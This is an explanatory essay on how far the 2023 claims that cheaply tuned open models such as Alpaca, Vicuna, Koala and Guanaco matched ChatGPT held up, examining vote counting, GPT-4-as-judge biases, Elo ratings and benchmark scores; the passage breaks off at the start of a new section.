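# How well the 2023 claims that open models matched ChatGPT held up

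## Open models and the ways of comparing assistants in early 2023

ChatGPT is a conversational assistant that OpenAI launched in late 2022, at first as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). It answers questions and follow-ups, drafts letters and fixes code. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the model behind it came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and people who compared something with "ChatGPT" in 2023 usually meant that model. OpenAI released a stronger one, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both ran only on OpenAI's own machines, so outsiders could send questions and read the replies but could not copy or inspect the models. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were also proprietary assistants of this kind. An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose weights (the numbers set by training) people can download and run themselves, whatever uses the licence allows.

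Between March and May 2023, several research groups took open models, trained them further for a few hundred dollars, and reported that the resulting models nearly equalled ChatGPT. Similar claims about GPT-4 came soon after. The reports spread widely, and according to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), many people in the technology world came to believe that the top AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage. The question is whether the claims held up under harder questions, more voters and corrected scores. The answer matters beyond the race between open and closed models, because several widely repeated results about making models helpful and safe depend on the same kinds of measurement.

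### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) reported that the base version of GPT-3, when given instructions, mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop.

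*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between a base model and a tuned version of it with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. The base model was told to output only the answer, but it replied with a whole sentence, which did contain the right answer (the money supply increases). When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, it listed "increasing the money supply" three times. The tuned version picked the right option and wrote three readable paragraphs about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

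The tuning in question is instruction tuning. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the base model further on them. One training pair might consist of the instruction "Rewrite this sentence in the past tense", the input "The train leaves at noon", and the output "The train left at noon". The developers join instruction and input into a single prompt and adjust the weights so that the output becomes a more probable continuation. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the quantity that training drives down as

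L = −Σ log p(t_j | t_<j), summed over the tokens of the answer only,

where p(t_j | t_<j) is the probability the model gives to token t_j after everything that came before it. The tokens of the request add nothing to the sum, so the model learns to answer requests and gets no practice in writing them.

OpenAI paid 40 contractors to supply the examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstration answers, then used the contractors' rankings of the model's outputs to train it further by reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a sibling of the models that came out of this work.

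Imitation replaces the contractors with a stronger model. A researcher would send the sentence about the train to ChatGPT and use the reply as the training output. People also call this distillation, though in the older sense of that word the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Someone imitating a closed service sees only its text, not those probabilities, its training data or its architecture. Gudibande and colleagues distinguish imitation of a single task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, from broad imitation of everything the stronger model does, which needs a far more varied set of examples.

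Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) built the assistant Alpaca at little cost. They started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model generate 52,000 new instructions with answers for under $500. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on these in three hours on eight graphics processors, for under $100 more. OpenAI's terms of use forbade developing competing models this way, which was one reason the team ruled out commercial use. Other groups, including Vicuna's, used conversations that people had already shared online.

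Training the base model was the expensive part of building an assistant, and in February 2023 Meta released one, LLaMA, to researchers under a licence that barred commercial use. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours, while Alpaca's tuning run took 24 processor-hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Alpaca was built on the smallest LLaMA, but it gives a fair idea of how much of the expense Meta had borne. The paper also reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests and ran on a single processor. Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that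 within weeks hobbyists had shrunk the 7-billion-parameter version to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, where it produced one token every ten seconds.

### Tests with known answers

The oldest way to compare two models is to give both the same test. Four tests come up repeatedly in the arguments over open models.

- MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25%.
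- GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a program checks each solution by running it against unit tests.
- Natural Questions has real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia that a model usually has to produce from memory.

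Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran three of these on untuned LLaMA models and on the two OpenAI models. The results give an idea of the gap that a cheap tuning run had to close. The figures are percentages correct.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval (ten tries) | 28.6 | 46.9 | 88.4 | 94.1 |

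Scores like these mean little unless the reader knows how the test was run. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scores 42.3 on MMLU here, where it saw no worked examples first, and 47.0 in the tests by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. On HumanEval it scores 28.6 when one success in ten tries is enough, and 15.8 in Touvron and colleagues' own test, which allowed a single try. Comparing two models using scores from different papers can therefore create a false gap or hide a real one.

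Exams also leave out most of what people use an assistant for, including tasks with no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post or a tactful email.

### Votes, win rates and Elo ratings

To compare models on open-ended requests, researchers show a person two answers to the same prompt, without saying which model wrote which, and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, for example, contractors preferred the largest tuned model to the base model of the same size 85% of the time.

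A win rate belongs to one pair of models, and with dozens of models the pairs multiply. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, borrowed the chess world's solution. On their public website a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes; the site reveals the names only afterwards. The votes feed an Elo rating, a single number per model, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one model leads another by d points, then

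expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a tie as half a win. Take a lead of 65 points. The exponent is −65/400, or −0.1625; ten to that power is about 0.69; and 1/1.69 is about 0.59. The leader should win some 59 comparisons in a hundred and lose the other 41. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. So a gap that looks decisive on a leaderboard can mean that users preferred the weaker model two times in five.

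In the original scheme, the ratings changed after every vote. A model's new rating is its old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual result (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected result, and K is a fixed step. With K at 10, the model with the 65-point lead gains about 4 points if it wins and loses about 6 if it loses. This method has the drawback that the order of the votes affects the final ratings. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), replaced it with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, and reported much steadier results. A rating gap is interpreted the same way under both methods.

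### Letting a model judge

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so in 2023 many groups compared assistants using a model, usually GPT-4, as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues describe three ways to do this: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or does either with a reference solution provided. Researchers often used the scores to compute a relative score, which is a model's total points divided by ChatGPT's total.

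The case for trusting such a judge rests largely on one finding, that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, and with GPT-4's self-contradictory verdicts counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4 still agrees with a human expert as often as a second expert does. But agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were in quality, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and claims of parity concern close pairs.

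Some of GPT-4's errors as a judge were mechanical. Given two very similar answers, it kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order, and it mostly favoured whichever came first. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the verdicts agree. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 when given a reference solution. Judges also favoured longer answers, which mattered a good deal once developers began competing for the top of a leaderboard.

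### Four things "matches ChatGPT" can mean

With three kinds of measurement in use, the claim that a model matched ChatGPT could mean at least four things: that people (or a judge) liked the two models' answers about equally often on everyday prompts, that the model had a high relative score, that the two were equally accurate on tests such as MMLU, or that the model was as useful as ChatGPT for one particular task. A company that sorts customer complaints, for example, may only need to know whether the model does that task as well.

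An open model can easily have a high relative score against ChatGPT and a low win rate. If a judge gives ChatGPT 10 out of 10 on every question and the open model 9, the open model's relative score is 90% and its win rate is zero.

Voters can like two models about equally even when one is much less accurate. In a hypothetical set of 100 everyday prompts, ninety ask for things like birthday messages and packing lists, which both ChatGPT and an open model do well, so the votes split 45 to 45. The other ten depend on a fact or a calculation. ChatGPT gets all ten right, while the open model gets four right and six wrong, all in the same assured tone. Voters notice two of the six mistakes and split the remaining eight prompts evenly, so the open model ends with 49 votes out of 100, nearly a tie. On an exam made up only of questions like the last ten, it would score 40% against ChatGPT's 100%.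 Even if voters caught all six mistakes, the open model would still get 47 votes, because so few of the prompts test its knowledge.

In one real transcript about the Federal Reserve, the tuned model told its user that when the Fed buys bonds, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. According to textbook economics, buying bonds raises their price and pushes interest rates down. GPT-4, acting as judge, called the model's answer relevant and accurate.

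Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also measured the split directly by scoring several versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on MMLU and with GPT-4 as judge. Tuning on about 3,000 selected conversations raised the judge's average mark from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, or from 35% to 75% of GPT-3.5's mark of 7.94. MMLU accuracy rose from 35.2% to 37.3%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Tuning on the full set of conversations, which had about 77 times as much text, raised MMLU accuracy to 47.1% and gave a judge's mark of 6.00.

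## March to May 2023: what was claimed for Alpaca, Koala, Vicuna and Guanaco

Most of the parity claims of spring 2023 concern four models: Stanford's Alpaca (13 March); Vicuna, by students at several universities (30 March); Berkeley's Koala (3 April); and the University of Washington's Guanaco (May). All four are cheaply fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Their makers tested them in different ways, so the figures that people later quoted side by side do not measure the same thing.

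### Alpaca and Koala: people compare the answers

The Alpaca team claimed less than many people remember. It compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that had written Alpaca's training answers, not with ChatGPT. On the day of the release, Willison copied the sentence "Alpaca behaves similarly to OpenAI's text-davinci-003". Taori and colleagues later softened this to "qualitatively similarly" and limited it to a "preliminary evaluation of single-turn instruction following" (one request and one answer).

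In a small blind evaluation, Alpaca's five student authors compared pairs of answers, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. Even if the comparisons were independent, the margin of error with 179 of them is about 7 percentage points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a win rate for Alpaca anywhere from 43% to 58%, a range of roughly 100 Elo points.

The questions also suited Alpaca. They came from the Self-Instruct project, which had also supplied the 175 seed examples and the method for generating Alpaca's training data, so the test requests probably resembled the training requests. The generation prompt, which Willison reproduced, limited the training tasks to ones a GPT model could complete, with answers of under 100 words. LMSYS, in *Vicuna* (2023), rejected the Self-Instruct questions for its own test because the best chatbots answered them so well that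 people struggled to tell the answers apart. A near-tie on such questions is weak evidence of equal ability. When the Stanford team tested Alpaca by hand, they found that it seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974.

Unlike Alpaca, Koala was compared directly with ChatGPT by human judges. A widely read summary of the comparison appeared in an internal Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau's entry on Koala, headed "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT", put the model's training cost at $100 and described the data as freely available. Sernau wrote that ChatGPT kept "a slight edge",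 but that more than half the time users either preferred Koala or had no preference.

That heading does not follow from the figure, because the figure counts every tie in Koala's favor. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons people prefer Koala in 31, ChatGPT in 49, and have no preference in 20. Koala is then "preferred or tied" 51% of the time, yet ChatGPT wins 61% of the comparisons in which people had a preference. Early votes on the public Chatbot Arena site also favored ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) lists Koala 133 points behind ChatGPT, which corresponds to losing about 68 comparisons in 100. Gudibande and Wallace, who had both worked on Koala, soon tested how much a model can learn by imitating ChatGPT.

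### Vicuna and its 90%

Vicuna made the percentage famous. LMSYS, then a group of nine students and three advisers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 free conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Sernau pointed out that people posted the exchanges that had impressed them, so the training data showed ChatGPT near its best. Training took a day on eight processors and cost about $300 instead of about $1,000, because the team rented cheap spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at short notice.

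The title of the Vicuna announcement claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The first paragraph raised this to "more than 90%* quality of OpenAI ChatGPT and Google Bard", and further down the team described Vicuna's answers as having "quality on par with ChatGPT", without an asterisk. In the asterisk's note, the team attributed the figure to "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and said more rigorous testing was still needed.

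In this evaluation, LMSYS compared Vicuna with four other chatbots. It chose eight categories of questions, including role play, coding, mathematics and Fermi problems (rough estimates from a few known facts). GPT-4 generated the questions, and LMSYS selected ten per category. LMSYS then gave GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to each question together, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LMSYS added up each chatbot's scores over the 80 questions, for a maximum of 800.

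| Opponent | Opponent's points | Vicuna's points | Opponent's points as a share of Vicuna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 101% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 109% |

The famous percentage is the bottom row turned upside down: 638 divided by 693 is 0.92.

### What 92% of the points amounts to

GPT-4 gave Vicuna an average of 7.98 out of ten and ChatGPT 8.66, so Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's mark. Such a percentage is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero, and the zero on this scale is a convention, as it is in Celsius. Subtracting five from every mark would leave the ranking of the models and the gaps between them unchanged, but would reduce Vicuna's 92% to 81%.

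Untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a very poor assistant, still scored 74% of Vicuna's points. Since Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's, this suggests that LLaMA would score about 68% of ChatGPT's. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 69% from a direct comparison on the same 80 questions. Vicuna's tuning therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. That is a respectable result for $300, but GPT-4 gave the marks, and equal differences in its marks may not reflect equal differences in quality.

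The starting score also changes with the questions. The untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gets 59% of ChatGPT's points on the Vicuna questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used other questions and another judging prompt, and found that GPT-4 gave the same model only 35% of GPT-3.5's score.

Vicuna's own total is just as unstable. GPT-4 gave the same 80 Vicuna answers 704 points when they were paired with Alpaca's and 638 when they were paired with ChatGPT's. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 was evidently scoring each answer relative to the one beside it, so the totals can't be read as measures of each model's quality on its own.

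LMSYS also published a win rate, which sounds less impressive. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 45% of the 80 questions, and rated ChatGPT's as better on the other 44. The team also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. They thought Vicuna was weak in those areas, so GPT-4 may well have given good marks to some of Vicuna's wrong answers.

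The judge's verdict could also depend on the order in which it read the answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to the same 80 questions twice, once in each order. Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed with the order on 37 questions, even though the researchers had instructed GPT-4 in the prompt not to let the order affect its judgment. When ChatGPT was the judge, it favored the second answer, and more strongly than GPT-4 had favored the first. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

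The same researchers found that answer order made almost no difference when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca. Vicuna won 92.5% of the questions whether its answer came first or second, and swapping the order changed only 4 verdicts. The order affected GPT-4's verdicts mainly when the two answers were similar in quality.

Three of the paper's authors also judged all 80 pairs themselves, and the majority opinion served as the reference. GPT-4, used in the ordinary way, agreed with it on 52.7% of the questions. Because some agreement would arise by luck, researchers often report kappa instead:

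κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases in which the judges agree and c is the share expected from chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.24. The three people averaged 0.54, although this flatters them a little, since each one's vote counted towards the majority.

Part of the trouble was that the prompt put the two marks before the explanation. A language model writes its text in sequence, so the explanation came too late to influence the marks. Wang, Li and colleagues put the explanation first, sampled three judgements with the two answers in each order, and averaged them. Agreement rose to 62.5% and kappa to 0.37. But a judge that disagrees with people on three out of eight close calls is still a poor way to tell 92% from 100%.

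### Guanaco and its 99.3%

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) made the strongest claim of the spring in *QLoRA*. They built the Guanaco models to demonstrate a tuning method that uses less memory. Tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in the usual way takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. QLoRA reduces this to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU.

The method first rounds every weight of the base model to one of 16 values, so that it takes up 4 bits instead of 16, and then leaves those weights alone. Next to them it places small matrices that training is allowed to change. A layer that used to compute Y = XW now computes

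Y = XW + s·X·L₁·L₂,

where X is the layer's input, W the frozen weights, s a constant, and L₁ and L₂ are two thin matrices. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. If L₁ is 4,096 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, and training adjusts only those. The shortcut cost next to nothing in accuracy. Across eight tuned LLaMA models the average MMLU score was 53.1%, against 53.0% for the same kind of tuning at 16 bits. This part of the paper rests on tests with known answers, and none of the doubts about GPT-4 as a judge touch it.

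Guanaco's training data was also unusual. It consisted of about 9,000 examples from OASST1, a set of conversations that members of the public wrote for the Open Assistant project, whose rules forbade using GPT models. Where contributors had written several replies, Dettmers and colleagues kept the top-ranked one. Unlike Vicuna, Guanaco had not been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so copying ChatGPT cannot explain its score. Tuning on a few thousand good human conversations was evidently enough to score well with the judge. The researchers also searched for overlap between the training data and the 80 Vicuna questions and found none.

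Tuning the largest Guanaco model took 24 hours on a single GPU. The abstract states that Guanaco reached "99.3% of the performance level of ChatGPT" on the Vicuna benchmark, and the introduction describes this as "essentially closing the gap". The abstract also states that "current chatbot benchmarks are not trustworthy" for judging how good a chatbot is.

The 99.3% is an average of two rather different results. With ChatGPT's answer first, Guanaco-65B got 96.7% of ChatGPT's points, and with its own answer first it got 101.9%. So Guanaco was slightly worse than ChatGPT or slightly better, depending on the layout of the prompt. Dettmers and colleagues noticed the effect and recommended averaging over both orders, which was an advance on Vicuna's single total. (GPT-4's own result went the other way for some reason, with 119.4% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 110.1% when it came second.)

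The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 points either way for that figure, or 94.9% to 103.7%. The intervals for Bard, at 94.8%, and Vicuna, at 94.9%, overlap with it. The paper lists identical numbers for Vicuna-13B and the 33-billion-parameter Open Assistant model, almost certainly because of a copying error. The 94.9% probably belongs to Vicuna, since the text puts Guanaco-33B, at 97.8%, three points ahead of Vicuna, so the Open Assistant result is best left out of any comparison.

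The scale left little room at the top. GPT-4 was well ahead of ChatGPT on MMLU and GSM8K but scored only 114.5% here. If ChatGPT averaged about 8.66, as it had in the LMSYS test, a perfect ten on every question would have come to 115%. GPT-4 scored about 15 points above Guanaco-65B on this scale, but when the same judge picked the better of two answers to the same 80 questions, GPT-4's Elo rating was 326 points higher, which corresponds to winning 87% of the time.

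Dettmers and colleagues thought the scale was the problem, since nobody had specified what an 8 out of 10 means from one question to the next. They recommended Elo ratings from paired comparisons and computed three sets. For the first, paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged answers to the Vicuna questions. For the second, GPT-4 judged answers to the same questions, and for the third it judged answers to 953 user messages from the Open Assistant collection.

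| Model | Paid raters, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 953 Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

The best evidence in Guanaco's favour comes from the paid raters, whose ratings put Guanaco-65B 107 points ahead of ChatGPT, equivalent to winning about 65% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged answers to the Open Assistant prompts, however, ChatGPT came out 7 points ahead, practically a tie. That set had twelve times as many prompts as the raters' set, and it came from the same project as Guanaco's training data, which should have helped Guanaco if anything.

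The human column is also odd because it places Guanaco-7B, the smallest model of the family, 94 points above ChatGPT and level with a version nearly five times its size. Guanaco-7B scored 36.6% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Dettmers and colleagues seem to have doubted the human ranking too, since they wrote elsewhere in the paper that tuned 7-billion-parameter models "do not reach the quality of ChatGPT". If the raters were wrong about the small model, it is hard to see why their verdict on the large one should prove parity. The raters probably liked the way the Guanaco models answered and seldom checked the facts.

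Agreement was low overall. The raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.42, and less when both models were strong. When the researchers compared Guanaco-65B and ChatGPT by hand, they disagreed about many of the answers. Between GPT-4 and the majority of the raters, kappa on single examples was 0.25, which means agreeing on half of the examples if chance alone would produce agreement on a third. GPT-4's ranking of whole models was closer to the raters' ranking, with a correlation of 0.55, though with so few models a couple of swaps would change that considerably. GPT-4 also rated itself far more highly than people did, at 1348 against 1176.

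The paper gives the GPT-4 ratings on the Vicuna questions with a margin of plus or minus 1 point. That margin comes from replaying the same matches in 10,000 random orders, so it doesn't account for the choice of the 80 questions. The ratings in the last column show how much a different set of questions can change the results.

The exam scores in the same paper are the clearest evidence against reading 99.3% as a measure of ability. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU before tuning and 62.2% after it was tuned into Guanaco. Dettmers and colleagues also tuned the same LLaMA model on FLAN v2, a large collection of academic language tasks. That version scored higher on MMLU, at 63.9%, but GPT-4 gave it only 48.4% of the points it gave ChatGPT. The two tuned models had nearly the same exam scores, yet their scores relative to ChatGPT were 51 points apart. Even Guanaco-7B, which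 scored 36.6% on MMLU, got 87.0% of ChatGPT's points.

The researchers who built Guanaco deliberately looked for its failures. When asked when the singer who popularised "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning" was born, Guanaco-65B confidently named the wrong singer. When asked to factorise 1833, it said the number was prime, then gave the factors as 2 × 3² × 17, which equals 306. The paper's correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, because it equals 2,193; the correct answer is 3 × 13 × 47. Arithmetic errors are easy to miss in confident prose, and paid raters judging chatbot answers were probably no better placed than the researchers to catch them.

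### "No moat", and what became of the caveats

Sernau's memo appeared on 4 May 2023, before Guanaco, and used the earlier results to make a business forecast. Sernau argued that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI, and that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". If so, neither company had a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, because customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Fortune dated the memo to early April, but the memo's timeline runs to 15 April, so either Fortune's date is slightly off or Sernau added to the text later.

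The memo cites three comparisons in support, and none of them is strong evidence. For Vicuna, Sernau put "parity" in quotation marks, said it was with Bard, and called the evaluation method "suspect". For Koala, the memo cites the vote that counted ties in Koala's favour. The third comparison is for Open Assistant's model, which people preferred to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, this figure falls to about 40% without some favourable outliers, and part of the preference probably came from the model's greater willingness to answer requests that ChatGPT refused.

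Much of the memo did not depend on parity. People were tuning models on a laptop in an evening and running them on phones, and Sernau had good reason to tell Google to take notice. But his commercial conclusion did require parity, because a company can still sell a model that is clearly better than the free ones. Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note saying that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

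The press handled the caveats better than one might expect. The Decoder's headline for its Vicuna article was that GPT-4 liked the chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT, which accurately described what LMSYS had measured. The article also mentioned twice that the team considered the method "non-scientific". Earlier in March, The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* had a more dramatic headline, but the summary at the top noted that Alpaca hallucinated more than OpenAI's model.

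Research papers still repeat these kinds of scores without their original caveats. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, from June 2025, credits Lion-13B with "98.38% capabilities of ChatGPT", on the same 80 questions and with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure is the average of 96.57% under one judging set-up and 100.18% under another. In October 2025, Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues repeated in *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that Guanaco had achieved 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark, and called this "a testament to QLoRA's efficiency". They did not mention that GPT-4 had assigned the scores, that the order of the answers moved the result by five points, or that the interval ran from 94.9% to 103.7%. They also credited Vicuna to CarperAI, which had no part in making it.

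## May 2023: the Berkeley experiment on imitating ChatGPT

In May 2023, eight researchers at Berkeley tested whether a small open model can acquire ChatGPT's abilities by training on ChatGPT's answers. They concluded that it learns ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Seven of the eight had announced Koala seven weeks earlier, along with a vote that compared it favourably with ChatGPT. In *Koala* (2023), Geng, Gudibande and colleagues had suggested that choosing training data carefully might improve open models more than making them bigger. They had also seen Koala state invented facts in a confident tone, and wondered whether small models learn a large model's confidence before its accuracy. The May experiment confirmed that worry, and the group reversed its advice about data.

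### Separating the data from the base model

Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public dataset comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They used these to tune GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They also varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. This let them test whether more ChatGPT answers would improve open assistants, as they should if the assistants lacked good examples, or whether only better base models would.

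Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers judged answers to 255 prompts. They saw ChatGPT's answer beside an imitation model's, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged the answers to each prompt, and the majority decided. The ratings cost about $5,000, roughly fifty times the price of training Koala. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the answers, and they tested the models on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval.

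### About 70% in the vote, no gain on the tests

The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like the Koala figure, this counts ties in the imitation model's favour, so ChatGPT won more comparisons than it lost if more than 40% were ties. Even so, the result was very good for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote that the quality of its answers had surprised them.

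GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but were less favorable to the imitation models. The paper describes GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT as only slightly larger than the workers', but judging by the scale of its charts, the comparable figure for the 13-billion-parameter model is below 50%.

Training on more ChatGPT answers soon stopped raising the workers' ratings, though using a larger base model continued to help. On the three tests, broad imitation did not improve on the untuned base model, and some scores fell.

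The 70% also depends on which prompts the workers saw. The researchers left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably. This was sensible, but it excluded a good part of what people use ChatGPT for. When the researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT requests by hand, 30% fell into these two groups, with eight about coding and seven not in English. The small models were probably weakest on these requests, because LLaMA was already far behind ChatGPT at programming before any tuning, and the researchers had tried to filter other languages out of the ShareGPT training data.

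As a rough calculation, suppose the missing requests make up 30% of normal use and ChatGPT would have won all of them. The imitation model's 70% would then fall to 49%. If the imitation model had matched or beaten ChatGPT on 35% of the missing requests, half its rate on the others, the overall figure would be about 60%. A sample of 50 is too small for a precise estimate, but the published number clearly applies to everyday requests in English, not to ChatGPT's work in general.

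The workers saw no programming problems, which also explains part of the conflict between the vote and the tests. A model could do well in the vote and badly on HumanEval without misleading anyone.

### Natural Questions

Natural Questions makes a better comparison, because many ordinary prompts depend on facts. Besides the broad mixture, Gudibande and colleagues built a narrow training set for this test. They started with ten real questions with short answers, such as who sang the rap song "Change Clothes" (Jay-Z), and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more in the same style, with answers. ChatGPT answered 31% of the test questions correctly.

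| Base model | Untuned | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The 13-billion-parameter model began 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation training on long conversations widened the gap to 16 points, while training on a much smaller, narrow set of 6,000 very short answers reduced it to 4.

Those 6,000 answers probably taught the model what kind of answer the test required, since they are unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test. Natural Questions gives credit only when an answer matches the reference exactly, so a model trained to reply in friendly paragraphs can lose a point even when its answer is correct. The drop from 20 to 15 may therefore be partly due to the model's conversational style rather than forgetting. The researchers blamed a mismatch between conversational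 training and the test. It is hard to tell how much the format hurt the score, because one part of the paper describes a prompt with three worked examples and another describes a prompt with none.

Whatever the mechanism, imitation worked well on a narrow task, and in that limited sense an open model could fairly "match ChatGPT" in 2023.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues added grade-school mathematics and news summaries to the tests in the revised conference version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). Imitation did not improve mathematics, but it did improve summaries. The 13-billion-parameter model's score, based on how many words its summaries shared with a reference summary, rose from 27.3 to 30.7 after broad imitation and to 33.6 after training on ChatGPT's summaries. ChatGPT scored 39.9. The researchers still wrote that broad imitation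 had improved none of the benchmarks, which this result contradicts. Two of the 50 sampled ShareGPT requests asked for summaries, so the model had probably been trained on some. The researchers also softened their abstract to acknowledge that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions, but they kept the claim that more imitation data would not close the gap.

Other groups' results also suggest that the flat scores were not inevitable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues clearly improved the smallest LLaMA's MMLU score by tuning it on shared conversations. In June, Wang, Ivison and colleagues partly disagreed with the Berkeley conclusion.

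### What the models did learn

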